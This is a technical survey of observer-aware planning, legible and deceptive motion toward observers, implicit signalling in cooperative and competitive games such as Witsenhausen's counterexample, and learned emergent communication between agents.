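*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) extends the idea from paths to MDPs. Its observer-aware MDP adds a set of possible types for the agent, such as its goals or abilities, and a rule that gives the observer's belief b about the type after any history. The reward R(s, a, b) can depend on this belief. For example, the designer can make an agent legible by penalising the distance between b and certainty about the true type, and add the ordinary task reward to keep the agent efficient.

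In most of their examples, the observer updates its belief after each step by

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × T(s′ | s, a, θ) × π̂(a | s, θ)

π̂(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a | θ) / α)

where θ is a type and Q*(s, a | θ) is the value of the action to an agent of that type. The temperature α reflects how often the observer expects the agent to choose a poor action. Miura and Zilberstein take this rule from psychological research by Chris Baker and colleagues, who found that it correlates well with people's own judgements about an agent's goal.

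The same model produces different behaviour when the reward or the types change. In one example, a car approaching a crossing tries to show a pedestrian that it has noticed them. The most legible policy is to brake immediately and keep braking until the car stops. In another, a robot has to stack blocks, one of which has an unusual shape. Picking up that block reduces a capable robot's reward by 1 and an incapable robot's by 3, so a capable robot picks it up and puts it down again to demonstrate its ability. As in Spence's model, the capable type loses less by signalling. But the observer here applies a fixed rule, which doesn't take into account whether an incapable robot would gain by imitating a capable one.

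If the robot is rewarded only for legibility, it may keep picking up the block. Miura and Zilberstein can prevent this by adding a type that acts at random and penalising the agent whenever the observer finds that type likely. In a maze, the same penalty shortens the agent's detour. This approach also addresses the problem Dragan and Srinivasa found, because the observer can now conclude that the agent has no sensible goal.

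Planning for an observer is much harder than solving an ordinary MDP, because the observer's belief, and so the reward, depends on everything the agent has done. Miura and Zilberstein prove that with a Bayesian observer, deciding whether any policy can earn a given reward within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. In their proof, each variable in a logical formula has its own type, and the observer rules out that type when the variable becomes false. The final belief therefore records every choice, and the reward can depend on whether the choices satisfy the formula. The problem is still NP-hard if the agent is restricted to policies that look only at the current state, even when actions are deterministic.

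These results concern the worst case. In their experiments, an exact search failed to solve some problems within an hour, but a search based on random simulations found better policies than one that ignored the observer, except on a problem where ignoring the observer was already optimal. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) reduces the computation by rounding the observer's belief to points on a regular grid. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein) presents a model in which the agent can use explicit messages as well as actions.

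### Legible plans from standard planners

A designer can also leave the planning software unchanged and choose among its plans. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) used a standard planner to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal. They calculated what an observer would infer about the goal after each step of each plan, then chose the plan with the highest average legibility after subtracting a penalty for length. They tested the method on nine standard planning domains, with four candidate goals in each problem. The table compares the chosen plans with the shortest ones in five of these domains.

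| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 times | 1.10 times | 1.26 times | 1.10 times |
| Logistics | 3.08 times | 3.21 times | 1.43 times | 1.17 times |
| Blocks world | 2.44 times | 6.24 times | 1.24 times | 2.54 times |
| Grid | 1.03 times | 1.35 times | 1.00 times | 1.22 times |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 times | 1.00 times | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |

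Longer plans improve legibility much more in some tasks than in others. On the campus, a plan that is 10% longer is about a third more legible, while in the grid a plan that is 35% longer is barely more legible. In the blocks world and logistics, the agent can raise its legibility score by repeating loops of actions, so the length penalty matters most there.

### An observer who sees only part of the behaviour

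The observer in the original observer-aware MDP sees every state and action. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) lets the observer see only some of what happens, while the agent knows exactly what the observer has seen. It also allows the hidden fact to change during the task, as when an agent switches goals. The general problem remains PSPACE-complete.

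In one maze, the agent has three possible goals and the observer can see only one row of cells. If the true goal is on the left, the agent enters the row at its left end, then leaves and re-enters that cell several times before continuing. Each reappearance makes the observer more confident that the goal is on the left. This increases the agent's discounted travel cost from 0.13 to 0.15, equivalent to about two extra moves. If the goal is in the middle, the cost rises from 0.11 to 0.18, equivalent to about eight extra moves.

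When the observer notices the agent in visible cells only half the time, the agent may choose a longer route with more visible cells. In another maze, the agent took the shorter route to its goal when the observer was certain to see it there, but took the longer route when the observer might miss it.

Lepers and colleagues also show why the task reward has to stay in the objective. When they rewarded one agent only for actions that the observer could predict, it stayed out of sight and chose "down" forever. The observer was wrong about where the agent was but correctly predicted "down" each time. Adding a small penalty for each move made the agent finish the task.

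### Rewarding information without a model of the observer

All these methods need a model of how the observer thinks. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, avoid this by rewarding or penalising the information in the actions themselves. Their agent maximises

E[r] + β I(A; G | S)

where r is the task reward, G is the goal, A is the action and S is the state. A positive β encourages the agent to act differently for different goals, which reveals the goal. A negative β encourages it to act alike whatever the goal, which hides it. They calculate the information as

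I(A; G | S) = E[ Σ π_g(a | s) log ( π_g(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) ]

Here π_g is the policy for goal g, and π₀ is the average of these policies, weighted by the goals' prior probabilities. The expectation is over goals and the states the agent visits. Strouse and colleagues also offer a version that uses I(S; G), for observers who see the states but not the actions.

Because π₀ uses the prior probabilities at every step, the formula treats each action as if the observer had forgotten all the earlier ones. If an agent goes left for one goal and right for the other, the formula counts a full bit at every step, although an observer who knows the agent's policy learns the goal from the first action.

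In the first experiment, the agent trained alone on a 5 × 5 grid where the goal was one of the two upper corners. With a positive β, it moved sideways towards the correct corner from its first step, whereas with a negative β it moved up as far as it could before turning. Both policies used shortest paths, so the agent gave up no reward.

Strouse and colleagues then trained a second agent, which had to reach the same corner but could learn which one only by watching the first. The second agent took about 30% longer when the first hid its goal than when the first revealed it. With β at zero, its time was in between, but closer to the revealing case. These figures come from the best of ten observers for each of five trained agents.

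In the second experiment, hiding the goal reduced the task reward. An agent needed a key to open the correct one of two doors. It could take the key for that door or detour to a master key that opened both. The observer started closer to the doors, so it would win the race if it learned the goal early. With a negative β, the agent learned to take the master key in about half of the training runs. The observer then won or tied much less than half the time, whereas it nearly always did so when the agent had a positive β or none.

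The observer in these experiments learned to interpret the agent's behaviour through long training. The information term does not reward the agent for being understandable to an observer without that training. If the agent followed each goal's policy when it had the other goal, I(A; G | S) would stay the same, and only the task reward keeps it from walking towards the wrong corner.

Later methods have brought the observer's beliefs back into the objective. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Faria and colleagues that rewards an action according to how probable it makes the true goal, given only the current state and action. Because this reward ignores earlier steps, the problem stays close to an ordinary MDP and the agent does not have to track the observer's belief. Liu and colleagues' own method rewards an action for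 bringing the observer's estimated belief closer to the true goal. In their motivating example, a leader knows which exit it and its follower must reach. The leader takes a longer but clearer route, which lets the follower take a short cut and reduces their combined moves from 18 to 16.

### Hiding a goal

An agent can hide its goal by pointing the observer towards a false one or by leaving several goals plausible. On the tiled floor, a robot bound for the kitchen could start with a diagonal step to the left. A caretaker who expects efficient paths would then be 64% sure that it was going to the office. But if the caretaker knew that kitchen-bound robots always start this way and office-bound robots go straight ahead, the diagonal step would immediately show that the robot was going to the kitchen. Miura and Zilberstein make the same point about an agent that heads for one goal to conceal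 another.

The robot can also be ambiguous without fooling the caretaker in this way. If it goes straight ahead at first whatever its goal, even a caretaker who knows its policy learns nothing from those steps. An office-bound robot loses no reward by doing this. A kitchen-bound robot loses nothing if the goals share one straight step, 0.59 if they share two and 1.17 if they share three. Strouse and colleagues' negative β encourages this kind of concealment because it reduces what any observer could learn from the actions.

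An agent may also want to reveal its goal to one observer while hiding it from another. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) give each observer a visible region and a motive from −1 (full opponent) to +1 (full ally). Their method looks for a path that is legible to allies and illegible to opponents, counting only the part of the path that each observer can see.

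In one scene, an ally and an opponent had partly overlapping views. A straight path had a legibility score of 0.438 for both observers. A path that stayed in the ally's view but avoided the opponent's raised the ally's score to 0.540 and reduced the opponent's to zero. The opponent's score was zero partly because the method, by convention, assigns no probability to the true goal when an observer sees nothing, although that observer could still guess. A path designed to mislead the opponent scored 0.539 for the ally and 0.294 for the opponent.

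This separation largely disappears when one observer sees only part of what the other sees. In a scene where the opponent had a full view and the ally a limited one, misleading the opponent lowered its score from 0.431 to 0.368, but the ally's score also fell, from 0.442 to 0.369. Both observers infer the goal in the same way, so without a secret code the agent cannot use the same stretch of path to inform one and mislead the other.

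Deception works best when the possible goals lie in opposite directions. In such a scene, heading for a false goal made the observer nearly certain for several steps that it was the real one, and reduced the path's legibility from 0.676 to 0.234. Yammanuru and colleagues warn that an opponent may learn to recognise a repeated deception, and suggest changing the false goal or switching to ambiguity.

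### When the observer has a different model

Even an honest signal can fail if the agent misjudges what the observer expects. In the tile example, the temperature α was 1, and the diagonal step to the left made the caretaker 64% sure of the office. A caretaker who expected the robot to choose its steps more carefully, with α at 0.25, would be 91% sure. One who expected a careless robot, with α at 4, would be 54% sure. A robot that assumed the wrong temperature could lose reward on a detour that hardly informs the caretaker, or take a larger detour than it needs.

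The observer may also have a different idea of what is efficient. To find out why HERB's direct reach hadn't seemed predictable, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected the robot to move. All five imagined different motions and gave different reasons, so no single cost function would have matched them all. One thought the hand was too big to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time.

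Sometimes the agent knows that the observer lacks information. Persiani and Hellström describe a rescue robot whose commander follows its progress on a map that doesn't show obstacles. Their method measures a plan's legibility on the commander's map and its cost on the robot's map. In the example, the robot crosses some obstacles because the easier route would appear to the commander to lead towards other rooms.

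The tests also included observers who missed some of the actions or their details. In logistics, the most legible plan was 3.08 times as legible as the shortest one when the observer saw everything, but only 1.15 times as legible when the observer missed 80%. In intrusion detection, the same ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.16. Missing more information therefore doesn't always make legibility harder to gain.

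*Show or Tell?* (2020) used a cooperative teaching game to compare demonstrations with language when teacher and learner did not perceive the same things. The mismatch impaired teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

### Showing versus doing

People also change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) presents a Bayesian model of teaching by demonstration and tests it in two experiments. Participants who were intentionally teaching a task behaved differently from those who were simply performing it, in the ways the model predicted. The teaching demonstrations also helped standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. These algorithms assume that the agent is simply doing the task,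 so a learner can benefit from a demonstration without recognising that it is meant to teach.

A learner can infer more from a demonstration by recognising that the actor intends to convey something as well as perform the action. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that communicative demonstration depends on the actor and learner sharing this understanding. A pause, repetition or exaggeration can then carry a special meaning.

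On the tiled floor, this understanding can make the detour unnecessary. A kitchen-bound robot that wants to reveal its goal starts with a diagonal step to the right, which doesn't lengthen its path. If the caretaker knows this, a first step straight ahead identifies the office, because a kitchen-bound robot would have turned. The office-bound robot can then take its shortest path and avoid the 0.83 that swinging left would have added. But it must be sure that the caretaker reasons this way, because a caretaker who assumes that the robot is only trying to be efficient would still consider the office and the kitchen equally likely after that step.

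## Signals between players who act in the same task

In the coding games, the designer had to choose a fixed bonus for a correct guess. When the receiver also acts in the task, no such bonus is needed, because information is worth whatever extra reward the receiver can earn with it. *Coordination using Implicit Communication* (Cuff and Zhao, 2011) gives the example of bridge. An opening bid of one club may signal to the bidder's partner that the bidder has no dominant suit, but it is also a real bid that affects how the hand is played.

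### Two players who have to match

Suppose a robot and a caretaker have to move the carpet in one of two rooms each day, and they succeed only if both go to the correct room. A fair coin flip determines the room for each day. The robot has the schedule for the whole year, while the caretaker has to guess. They choose rooms simultaneously each morning, and in the evening both learn where the other went and which room was correct. They can agree on a plan before the year starts but cannot talk afterwards.

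This matching game comes from *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2006), a paper on repeated games in which a better-informed player can give up reward to communicate. If the robot always goes to the correct room, the caretaker learns nothing about the next day, and the two succeed half the time. To do better, the robot must sometimes go to the wrong room as a signal.

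Finch (2014), in *Online Matching Coins*, works through some simple plans. In one, the players divide the days into pairs. On the first day of each pair, the robot signals which room will be correct on the second day of the next pair by going to that room, and the caretaker then goes there on both days of the next pair. The players always succeed on the second day of a pair and succeed by luck on a quarter of first days, so their overall success rate is 62.5%.

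A better plan uses blocks of three days. The caretaker spends the whole block in the room that is correct on most of its days. If that room is correct on only two days, the caretaker is in the wrong place on the third whatever the robot does, so the robot can use that day to indicate the best room for the next block without losing anything. In one block out of four, the same room is correct on all three days, and the robot has to risk the last day's success to send its signal. This plan succeeds on 17 days out of 24, or 71%.

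### The entropy condition

Let X be the correct room, A the robot's choice and B the caretaker's. Gossner and colleagues determined which long-run frequencies of (X, A, B) the players can achieve. In the notation of Cuff and Zhao, the condition is

H(A | X, B) ≥ I(X; B)

The right-hand side is the information the caretaker needs per day to match the correct room as often as planned. The left-hand side is the uncertainty about the robot's choice that remains once the other two are known, and it limits how much the robot can convey. Le Treust and Lasaulce (2012), in *Transforming Monitoring Structures with Resilient Encoders. Application to Repeated Games*, interpret the condition as Shannon's requirement that a source's rate stay below the channel's capacity.

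Cuff and Zhao's proof that the condition is necessary takes only a few steps. The schedule determines the robot's actions, so over n days the rooms and actions together have an entropy of nH(X), the same as the rooms alone. The robot's earlier actions determine the caretaker's choice each day, so each day adds at most H(X, A | B) to this total. Therefore

H(X) ≤ H(X, A | B) = H(X | B) + H(A | X, B)

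and subtracting H(X | B) from both sides gives the condition.

To come close to the limit, the players divide the days into long blocks and agree on a numbered list of plans for the caretaker. During each block, the robot looks for a plan that suits the next block. It then picks a sequence of actions that suits the current block and encodes that plan's number. The list is long enough if the number contains slightly more than I(X; B) bits per day, and the robot can convey the number if it contains slightly fewer than H(A | X, B) bits per day.

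For the two rooms, let x be the share of days on which both players are correct. Adding H(B | X) to both sides of the condition turns it into H(A, B | X) ≥ H(B). By symmetry, the caretaker visits each room equally often, so H(B) is 1 bit. The left-hand side is largest when the three kinds of failure are equally common, so the best x satisfies

h(x) + (1 − x) log₂ 3 = 1

where h(x) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities x and 1 − x. The solution is x = 0.8107. Cuff and Zhao print the value as .82, but Finch gives 0.8107, as do Briceño-Arias and Le Treust (2025), in *Bregman proximal gradient method for linear optimization under entropic constraints*.

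| | Caretaker correct | Caretaker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot correct | 81.1% | 6.3% |
| Robot wrong | 6.3% | 6.3% |

On days when the caretaker is going to be wrong, the robot picks either room equally often, which conveys one bit without reducing the success rate. On the other days, it goes to the wrong room about 7% of the time. Its choices convey 0.45 bits per day on average, exactly the amount the caretaker needs to be correct on 87% of days. If the robot could send messages without affecting its choice of room, the players would succeed every day.

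Cuff and Zhao found that the best success rate stays the same if the caretaker never learns which room was correct. Finch's three-day plan works unchanged, because the caretaker can stay in the same room for the next block unless the robot has gone to the other one. The optimal strategy of Gossner and colleagues uses the past correct rooms, so the players need a different code to reach the best rate without them. But if the robot learned each day's room only that morning, instead of in advance, the caretaker could learn nothing about the room from the robot's earlier actions, and the players would succeed half the time.

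*Coordination in Distributed Networks via Coded Actions with Application to Power Control* (Larrousse, Lasaulce and Bloch, 2015) extends the condition to a partner who sees only a noisy observation Y of the sender's action. The limit on the left becomes I(A; Y | X, B). If the caretaker misreads the robot's choice one day in ten but still learns the correct room each evening, the best success rate falls to about 73%.

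Larrousse and colleagues apply their results to two radio transmitters that interfere with each other, only one of which has information about how good the radio links will be. In a simple scheme, the informed transmitter uses its power level in every other time slot to signal the next slot's conditions, and both transmitters then set their power in that next slot accordingly. Better codes let the informed transmitter signal and transmit usefully in the same slot. The paper assumes that this transmitter has information about all future conditions. Larrousse and colleagues defend the assumption because it gives an upper bound on what shorter forecasts could achieve, and they note that a phone user's movements are partly predictable.

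Signals can also go in both directions. In one of Finch's variants, each player has to guess one of two coins but sees only the other player's coin in advance. The players can guess correctly 80.4% of the time on average.

For other payoffs, there is rarely a formula for the best frequencies. The average payoff is linear in the frequencies and the entropy condition defines a convex set, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Briceño-Arias and Le Treust developed an algorithm that solved random problems with 32,000 unknowns in about six minutes on average.

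### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The matching game has a finite number of actions and a code spread over many days. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, studied a problem with only two moves, in which the first player's move changes the quantity that the second has to control. For example, a trolley might stop at a random distance from its mark. A small robot measures the distance exactly, but pushing the trolley drains its battery. A powerful machine then moves the trolley without draining a battery, but its camera is blurred. Both want the trolley to end up on the mark.

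The starting position x₀ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². The first controller sees x₀ and chooses u₁, and the second sees y and chooses u₂:

x₁ = x₀ + u₁  y = x₁ + v  x₂ = x₁ − u₂

The camera noise v is Gaussian with variance 1. The two controllers minimise

E[ k² u₁² + x₂² ]

where k² is the price of the first controller's effort. If the second controller knew x₀, the cost would be zero, because the first could do nothing and the second could correct the whole error.

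Linear rules are optimal in a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) system with a single controller that forgets nothing. Witsenhausen proved that they can be suboptimal when there are two controllers and the second doesn't know what the first observed. Many engineers had expected linear rules to be optimal more generally.

A linear first controller multiplies x₀ by some factor λ, and the second's best response is then linear too. The cost is

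k²σ²(1 − λ)² + λ²σ² / (1 + λ²σ²)

With k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the lowest value is 0.96. The first controller can achieve this by leaving the trolley almost where it is or by moving it almost all the way to the mark.

Witsenhausen's nonlinear rule moves the trolley to +σ if it starts on the positive side and to −σ otherwise. The camera can then distinguish the two positions almost perfectly, because they are ten units apart, and the second controller corrects the rest. Using more than two positions reduces the total penalty further, because the first controller doesn't have to move the trolley as far.

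| First controller's rule | Cost of its effort | Remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule (λ = 0.958) | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Move to the mark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Move to +5 or −5 | 0.404 | 0.000 | 0.404 |
| Move to the nearest multiple of 6.5 | 0.141 | 0.030 | 0.171 |

The step rules work because the first controller sends a message through the trolley's position. Closer steps would take less effort but would be harder to tell apart with the camera. As k approaches zero with kσ held at 1, the lowest cost of any linear rule approaches 1, while the cost of the two-position rule approaches 0.404.

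Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists but could not identify it. Wu and Verdú later showed that the optimal first rule is strictly increasing, so it cannot be a step rule, which sends a whole range of starting points to one position. Evenly spaced steps are still a reasonable choice. In numerical comparisons across all values of k and σ, their cost was never more than eight times a lower bound on the optimum.

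The difficulty also depends on the cost function. In *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, Bansal and Basar proved for a family of such two-stage problems that linear rules are optimal whenever the cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product, because expanding x₂² = (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)² gives the term −2u₁u₂.

### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

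Dynamic programming solves an MDP backwards. It first finds the best action in each state at the last step, then uses the resulting values to find the best action at the step before. This works because the value of a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it or on what it would have done elsewhere.

Witsenhausen's last step has no such solution. Suppose the camera shows the trolley at y = 4. If the first controller does nothing, the best estimate of the trolley's position is 3.85. If it moves the trolley to +5 or −5, the best estimate is 5, and if it moves it to a multiple of 6.5, the best estimate is 6.4. The second controller therefore needs to know the first one's whole rule, including the moves it would have made from other starting points. The first step cannot be solved one starting point at a time either, because the benefit of moving the trolley from 2 to 5 depends on how the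 second controller interprets positions near 5.

Improving the two rules one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. Witsenhausen proved that if one controller keeps its part of the best linear pair, the other cannot improve on its own part, even with a nonlinear rule. Reaching the costs of 0.404 and 0.171 requires changing both rules together. Babbling in the hall can persist for the same reason, because neither player gains by changing its rule alone.

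### Planning over beliefs that both players can compute

The common-information method, which Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis published in 2013, restores a backward calculation for many cooperative problems. It adds an imaginary coordinator who knows only the information that all the players share. Because the coordinator doesn't have the robot's private information, it chooses a prescription rather than an action. A prescription is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the robot might privately know. The robot then takes the action that the rule assigns to what it actually knows.

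Everyone knows the prescription, so after seeing the action everyone can apply Bayes' rule and arrive at the same public belief b about the private information. This belief takes the place of the state:

V_t(b) = max E[ r_t + V_{t+1}(b′) ]

The maximum is over prescriptions for all the players, r_t is their shared reward and b′ is the next public belief. The coordinator chooses a whole prescription at once, so it takes into account what the robot would have done with other information. The players do not need a real coordinator, because each can do the same calculation in advance, provided they all break ties in the same way.

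In the hall, turning right instead of left adds two steps. Suppose opening the correct room is worth ζ steps, and the kitchen is correct on nine days in ten. A fixed code in which right means "kitchen" would add 1.8 steps a day on average. The coordinator would instead use right to mean "office", the rarer room, which would add only 0.2 steps a day on average. The signal is worth sending if ζ is above 2, whatever the public belief.

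The calculation changes if signals also inform later decisions. Suppose the correct room is the same as the day before with probability 0.9, and the caretaker learns about it only from the robot's route. If the robot signals every day, the public belief each morning is 90% for yesterday's room. The best prescription is then to go right only when the room has changed, so a right turn means "kitchen" on some days and "office" on others. Signalling this way adds 0.2 steps a day on average, compared with one step for a fixed code.

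Skipping a day's signal saves the robot 0.2 steps on average. But the next day, the probability that the room differs from the last one reported is 18% instead of 10%, so the next signal takes 0.16 more steps on average. Overall, skipping saves only 0.04 steps, and it raises the probability that the caretaker opens the wrong room on the skipped day by 10 percentage points. Signalling every day is therefore best whenever ζ is above 0.4, compared with a threshold of 2 when the rooms are independent.

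Methods for learning to play the card game Hanabi have used the same public belief. The coordinator's calculation resembles the one for control-coding capacity, except that it measures information by the later reward it brings rather than in bits.

### How hard the problem is

The common-information method makes planning possible in principle, but there may be too many prescriptions to compare. With four actions and ten possible private observations, one player has 4¹⁰ prescriptions, or about a million, at a single step. If private observations accumulate over time, each prescription must cover more and more cases.

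Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in 2002 that no method can avoid this difficulty in general. They studied agents who share a reward, act for a finite number of steps and observe a hidden state separately. Planning takes polynomial time for one agent with full information and is PSPACE-complete for one agent with noisy observations. With two or more agents it is NEXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every such planning problem.

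Even two moves can be hard to plan. The Chinese Wikipedia article *Witsenhausen反例* reports that Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved Witsenhausen's counterexample NP-complete. Their proof concerns a version with finitely many values. This is a worst-case result, and the hall example, with two private values and two actions, can be solved by hand.

### Players with different interests

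The sender in the matching game uses every bit it can convey, but a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's may not want to. *Strategic Communication with Side Information at the Decoder* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) studies a sender who commits to a code for long sequences of states, and a receiver who then acts in its own interest. The sender wants to produce favourable beliefs in the receiver, which may take fewer bits than the channel allows. In Lipnowski and Ravid's two-state example, the committed sender's best rule conveys 0.46 bits per state, so a sender with a channel of one bit per state would leave more than half of its capacity unused.

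Le Treust and Tomala also give the receiver some information of its own. This can help the sender by making new beliefs possible, or hurt it by leading the receiver to take actions the sender would rather prevent.

If nobody can commit, each player's strategy must be a best response to the others' strategies, given that player's beliefs. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015) adapt the common-information method to this case in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*. In their model, several agents act over a finite number of steps. Each has a private state, and everyone sees the public state, all past actions and some noisy observations. Ouyang and colleagues look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires every agent to act optimally after every history.

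Signalling arises when an agent's action depends on its private information and others have a use for what the action reveals. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish four situations:

| Whose payoff the private information affects | Example | Does signalling occur? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's, now and later | A robot's destination in a shared corridor | Yes, because others use it to predict the robot's moves |
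| Other agents', later | Cheap talk | Only if the agent gains by informing them |
| The agent's now and other agents' later | Spence's job market, cooperating controllers | Only if the agent gains by informing them |
| Nobody's after the current step | A puddle that has dried by the next day | No |

In the last case, beliefs about anything that still matters don't depend on the agents' strategies, so one can calculate the beliefs first and then the strategies. In the other cases, the beliefs depend on the strategies, and which strategies are optimal depends on the beliefs.

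Ouyang and colleagues handle this circular dependence one step at a time. They restrict each agent to strategies that depend on its current private state, the public state and the public belief. At the last step, they find an equilibrium of a one-step game for each possible public belief, which gives every agent a value for every private state it might be in. At the step before, they add these values to the immediate payoffs. The next belief depends on the strategies at this step, so they need strategies that are optimal under a given belief update and that yield the same update when Bayes' rule is applied to them. They repeat this procedure back to the first step.

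A two-night game, modelled on an example by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, shows how the calculation works and where it can fail. Only one of two rooms has a working socket, and only the robot knows which. Each night, the robot and a rival simultaneously choose a room. If the robot picks the room with the working socket and the rival picks the other, the robot gains 1 and the rival loses 1. The rival sees which room the robot chose, but not whether it charged. At first, the rival thinks each room is equally likely to have the working socket.

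On the second night, the robot has no reason to hide what it knows, so it goes to the working socket. The rival blocks the likelier room. If the rival's belief in one room is p, the robot's expected gain is therefore the smaller of p and 1 − p. On the first night, suppose the robot goes to the working socket with probability s, where s is at least 1/2, and the rival chooses at random. The robot gains s/2 that night and 1 − s the next, for a total of

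s/2 + (1 − s) = 1 − s/2

The robot's total gain over the two nights is largest at s = 1/2, where it is 3/4. A robot that went straight to the working socket would gain only 1/2, all of it on the first night. The robot should therefore wait until the second night to use what it knows.

For this to be an equilibrium, the robot must not gain by going straight to the working socket on the first night. It doesn't if, on the second night, the rival goes with probability 3/4 to the room the robot chose on the first. The robot then expects 1/2 + 1/4 if it starts at the working socket and 0 + 3/4 if it starts in the other room, so both choices give the same total. The rival is willing to do this because it still considers both rooms equally likely to have the working socket.

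But the rival's choice now depends on which room the robot visited, even though the public belief is 1/2 either way. Under the restriction of Ouyang and colleagues, the rival would have to act the same way after both visits. The robot would then prefer the working socket on the first night, and the rival's belief could no longer stay at 1/2. This game has no equilibrium of the restricted kind unless the modeller makes the robot's last choice part of the public state. Ouyang and colleagues prove that such equilibria exist only for a subclass of their games.

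The restriction can also exclude equilibria in which players reward or punish past behaviour that no longer affects anyone's payoff. Under Renault and colleagues' quota, for example, the caretaker must remember how many times the robot has said "heavy", and a belief about today's job doesn't include that number. Ouyang and colleagues don't consider such uses of the past signalling, because these coordinate behaviour without conveying private information. They assume that all actions are public and that, given the actions, each agent's private state evolves independently of the others'. Their model therefore doesn't cover a caretaker who only sometimes sees which way the robot went, or two robots whose private information comes from the same hidden schedule.

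## Learning to signal by trial and error

The coordinator in the common-information method knows the whole task and chooses both players' rules at once. Agents that learn from experience usually have neither advantage. Each tries actions, observes its reward and shifts towards the actions that have brought the most reward, while the other agent is changing its behaviour too.

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, use a very simple learner. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward from action a in situation s. After each attempt, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward r it has just received:

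Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate. The learner usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others, though less often over time.

### How two learners end up babbling

Suppose the robot and the caretaker both learn this way. Opening the correct room is worth 3 to each of them, and the right-hand route reduces the robot's reward by 2. The full code, left for the office and right for the kitchen, would earn the robot 2 a day on average. If it always goes left and the caretaker guesses, it earns 1.5. All estimates start at zero, α is 0.1, and at first both choose at random. Their first four days might go as follows:

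| Day | Room | Route | Caretaker opens | Robot's reward | Robot's new estimate | Caretaker's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office | Left | Office | 3 | Left for office: 0.3 | Office after left: 0.3 |
| 2 | Kitchen | Right | Office | −2 | Right for kitchen: −0.2 | Office after right: 0 |
| 3 | Kitchen | Left | Kitchen | 3 | Left for kitchen: 0.3 | Kitchen after left: 0.3 |
| 4 | Office | Right | Office | 1 | Right for office: 0.1 | Office after right: 0.3 |

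The robot now prefers left for both rooms. Other sequences would give different early estimates, but they would still favour left on average. While the caretaker is guessing, going left earns the robot an average of 1.5 and going right loses it 0.5, whichever room is correct. As the robot settles on the left-hand route, the caretaker learns that both rooms are equally good guesses after a left turn, and sees too few right turns to learn much from them.

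Turning right on kitchen days benefits the robot only if it raises the probability that the caretaker opens the kitchen by more than two-thirds. The caretaker has no reason to react so strongly until the robot turns right mainly on kitchen days, so neither can get out of babbling by making a small change alone.

That threshold disappears when messages are free, and one learner can learn from a slight tendency in the other. But babbling can still persist, as Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. If one act is clearly best without any message, the receiver should ignore a sender whose messages are nearly random. For example, if the kitchen is correct on nine days in ten, the caretaker should open the office only after a message that is more than nine times as likely on office days as on kitchen days. Designers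 often reward learners for varying their choices so that they explore, which pushes the sender back towards random messages.

### Training the two together

In 2016, Jakob Foerster and colleagues compared two ways to train communicating agents. In RIAL, each agent learned separately from the task's reward, like the robot and the caretaker above, so the sender could find out that a day went badly but not which change to its message would have helped. In DIAL, the sender also received a gradient through the message channel, which showed how a small change in the message would have affected the receiver's results.

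Eccles and colleagues report that simple versions of the first method performed poorly and that joint training did better. But they object that joint training in effect treats several agents as one. It requires access to the receiver's internal parameters, which a designer has in a simulation but may not have when the receiver is a person or another company's robot.

### Rewarding information and attention

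Eccles and colleagues kept the learners separate and gave each an additional objective. The sender's objective rewards mutual information between its message and what it has experienced, similar to the term Strouse and colleagues used to make an agent reveal its goal. Maximising this information directly worked badly, so they trained the sender to vary its messages overall but keep a fixed, moderate amount of randomness in each situation. For example, with two equally likely rooms and two messages, half a bit of randomness in each room would mean sending that room's usual message 89% of the time.

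The receiver's objective rewards it for acting differently after a message than it would have without one. Neither objective favours a useful code, because a sender can convey facts that don't matter and a receiver can respond to messages in harmful ways. The objectives are meant only to get one agent to start using the channel, so that the other has something to learn from. In the hall, a bonus of more than 1 per bit would make the full code better than always going left, even while the caretaker ignored the route. Once the caretaker had learned the code, the robot would have reason to keep using it without the bonus.

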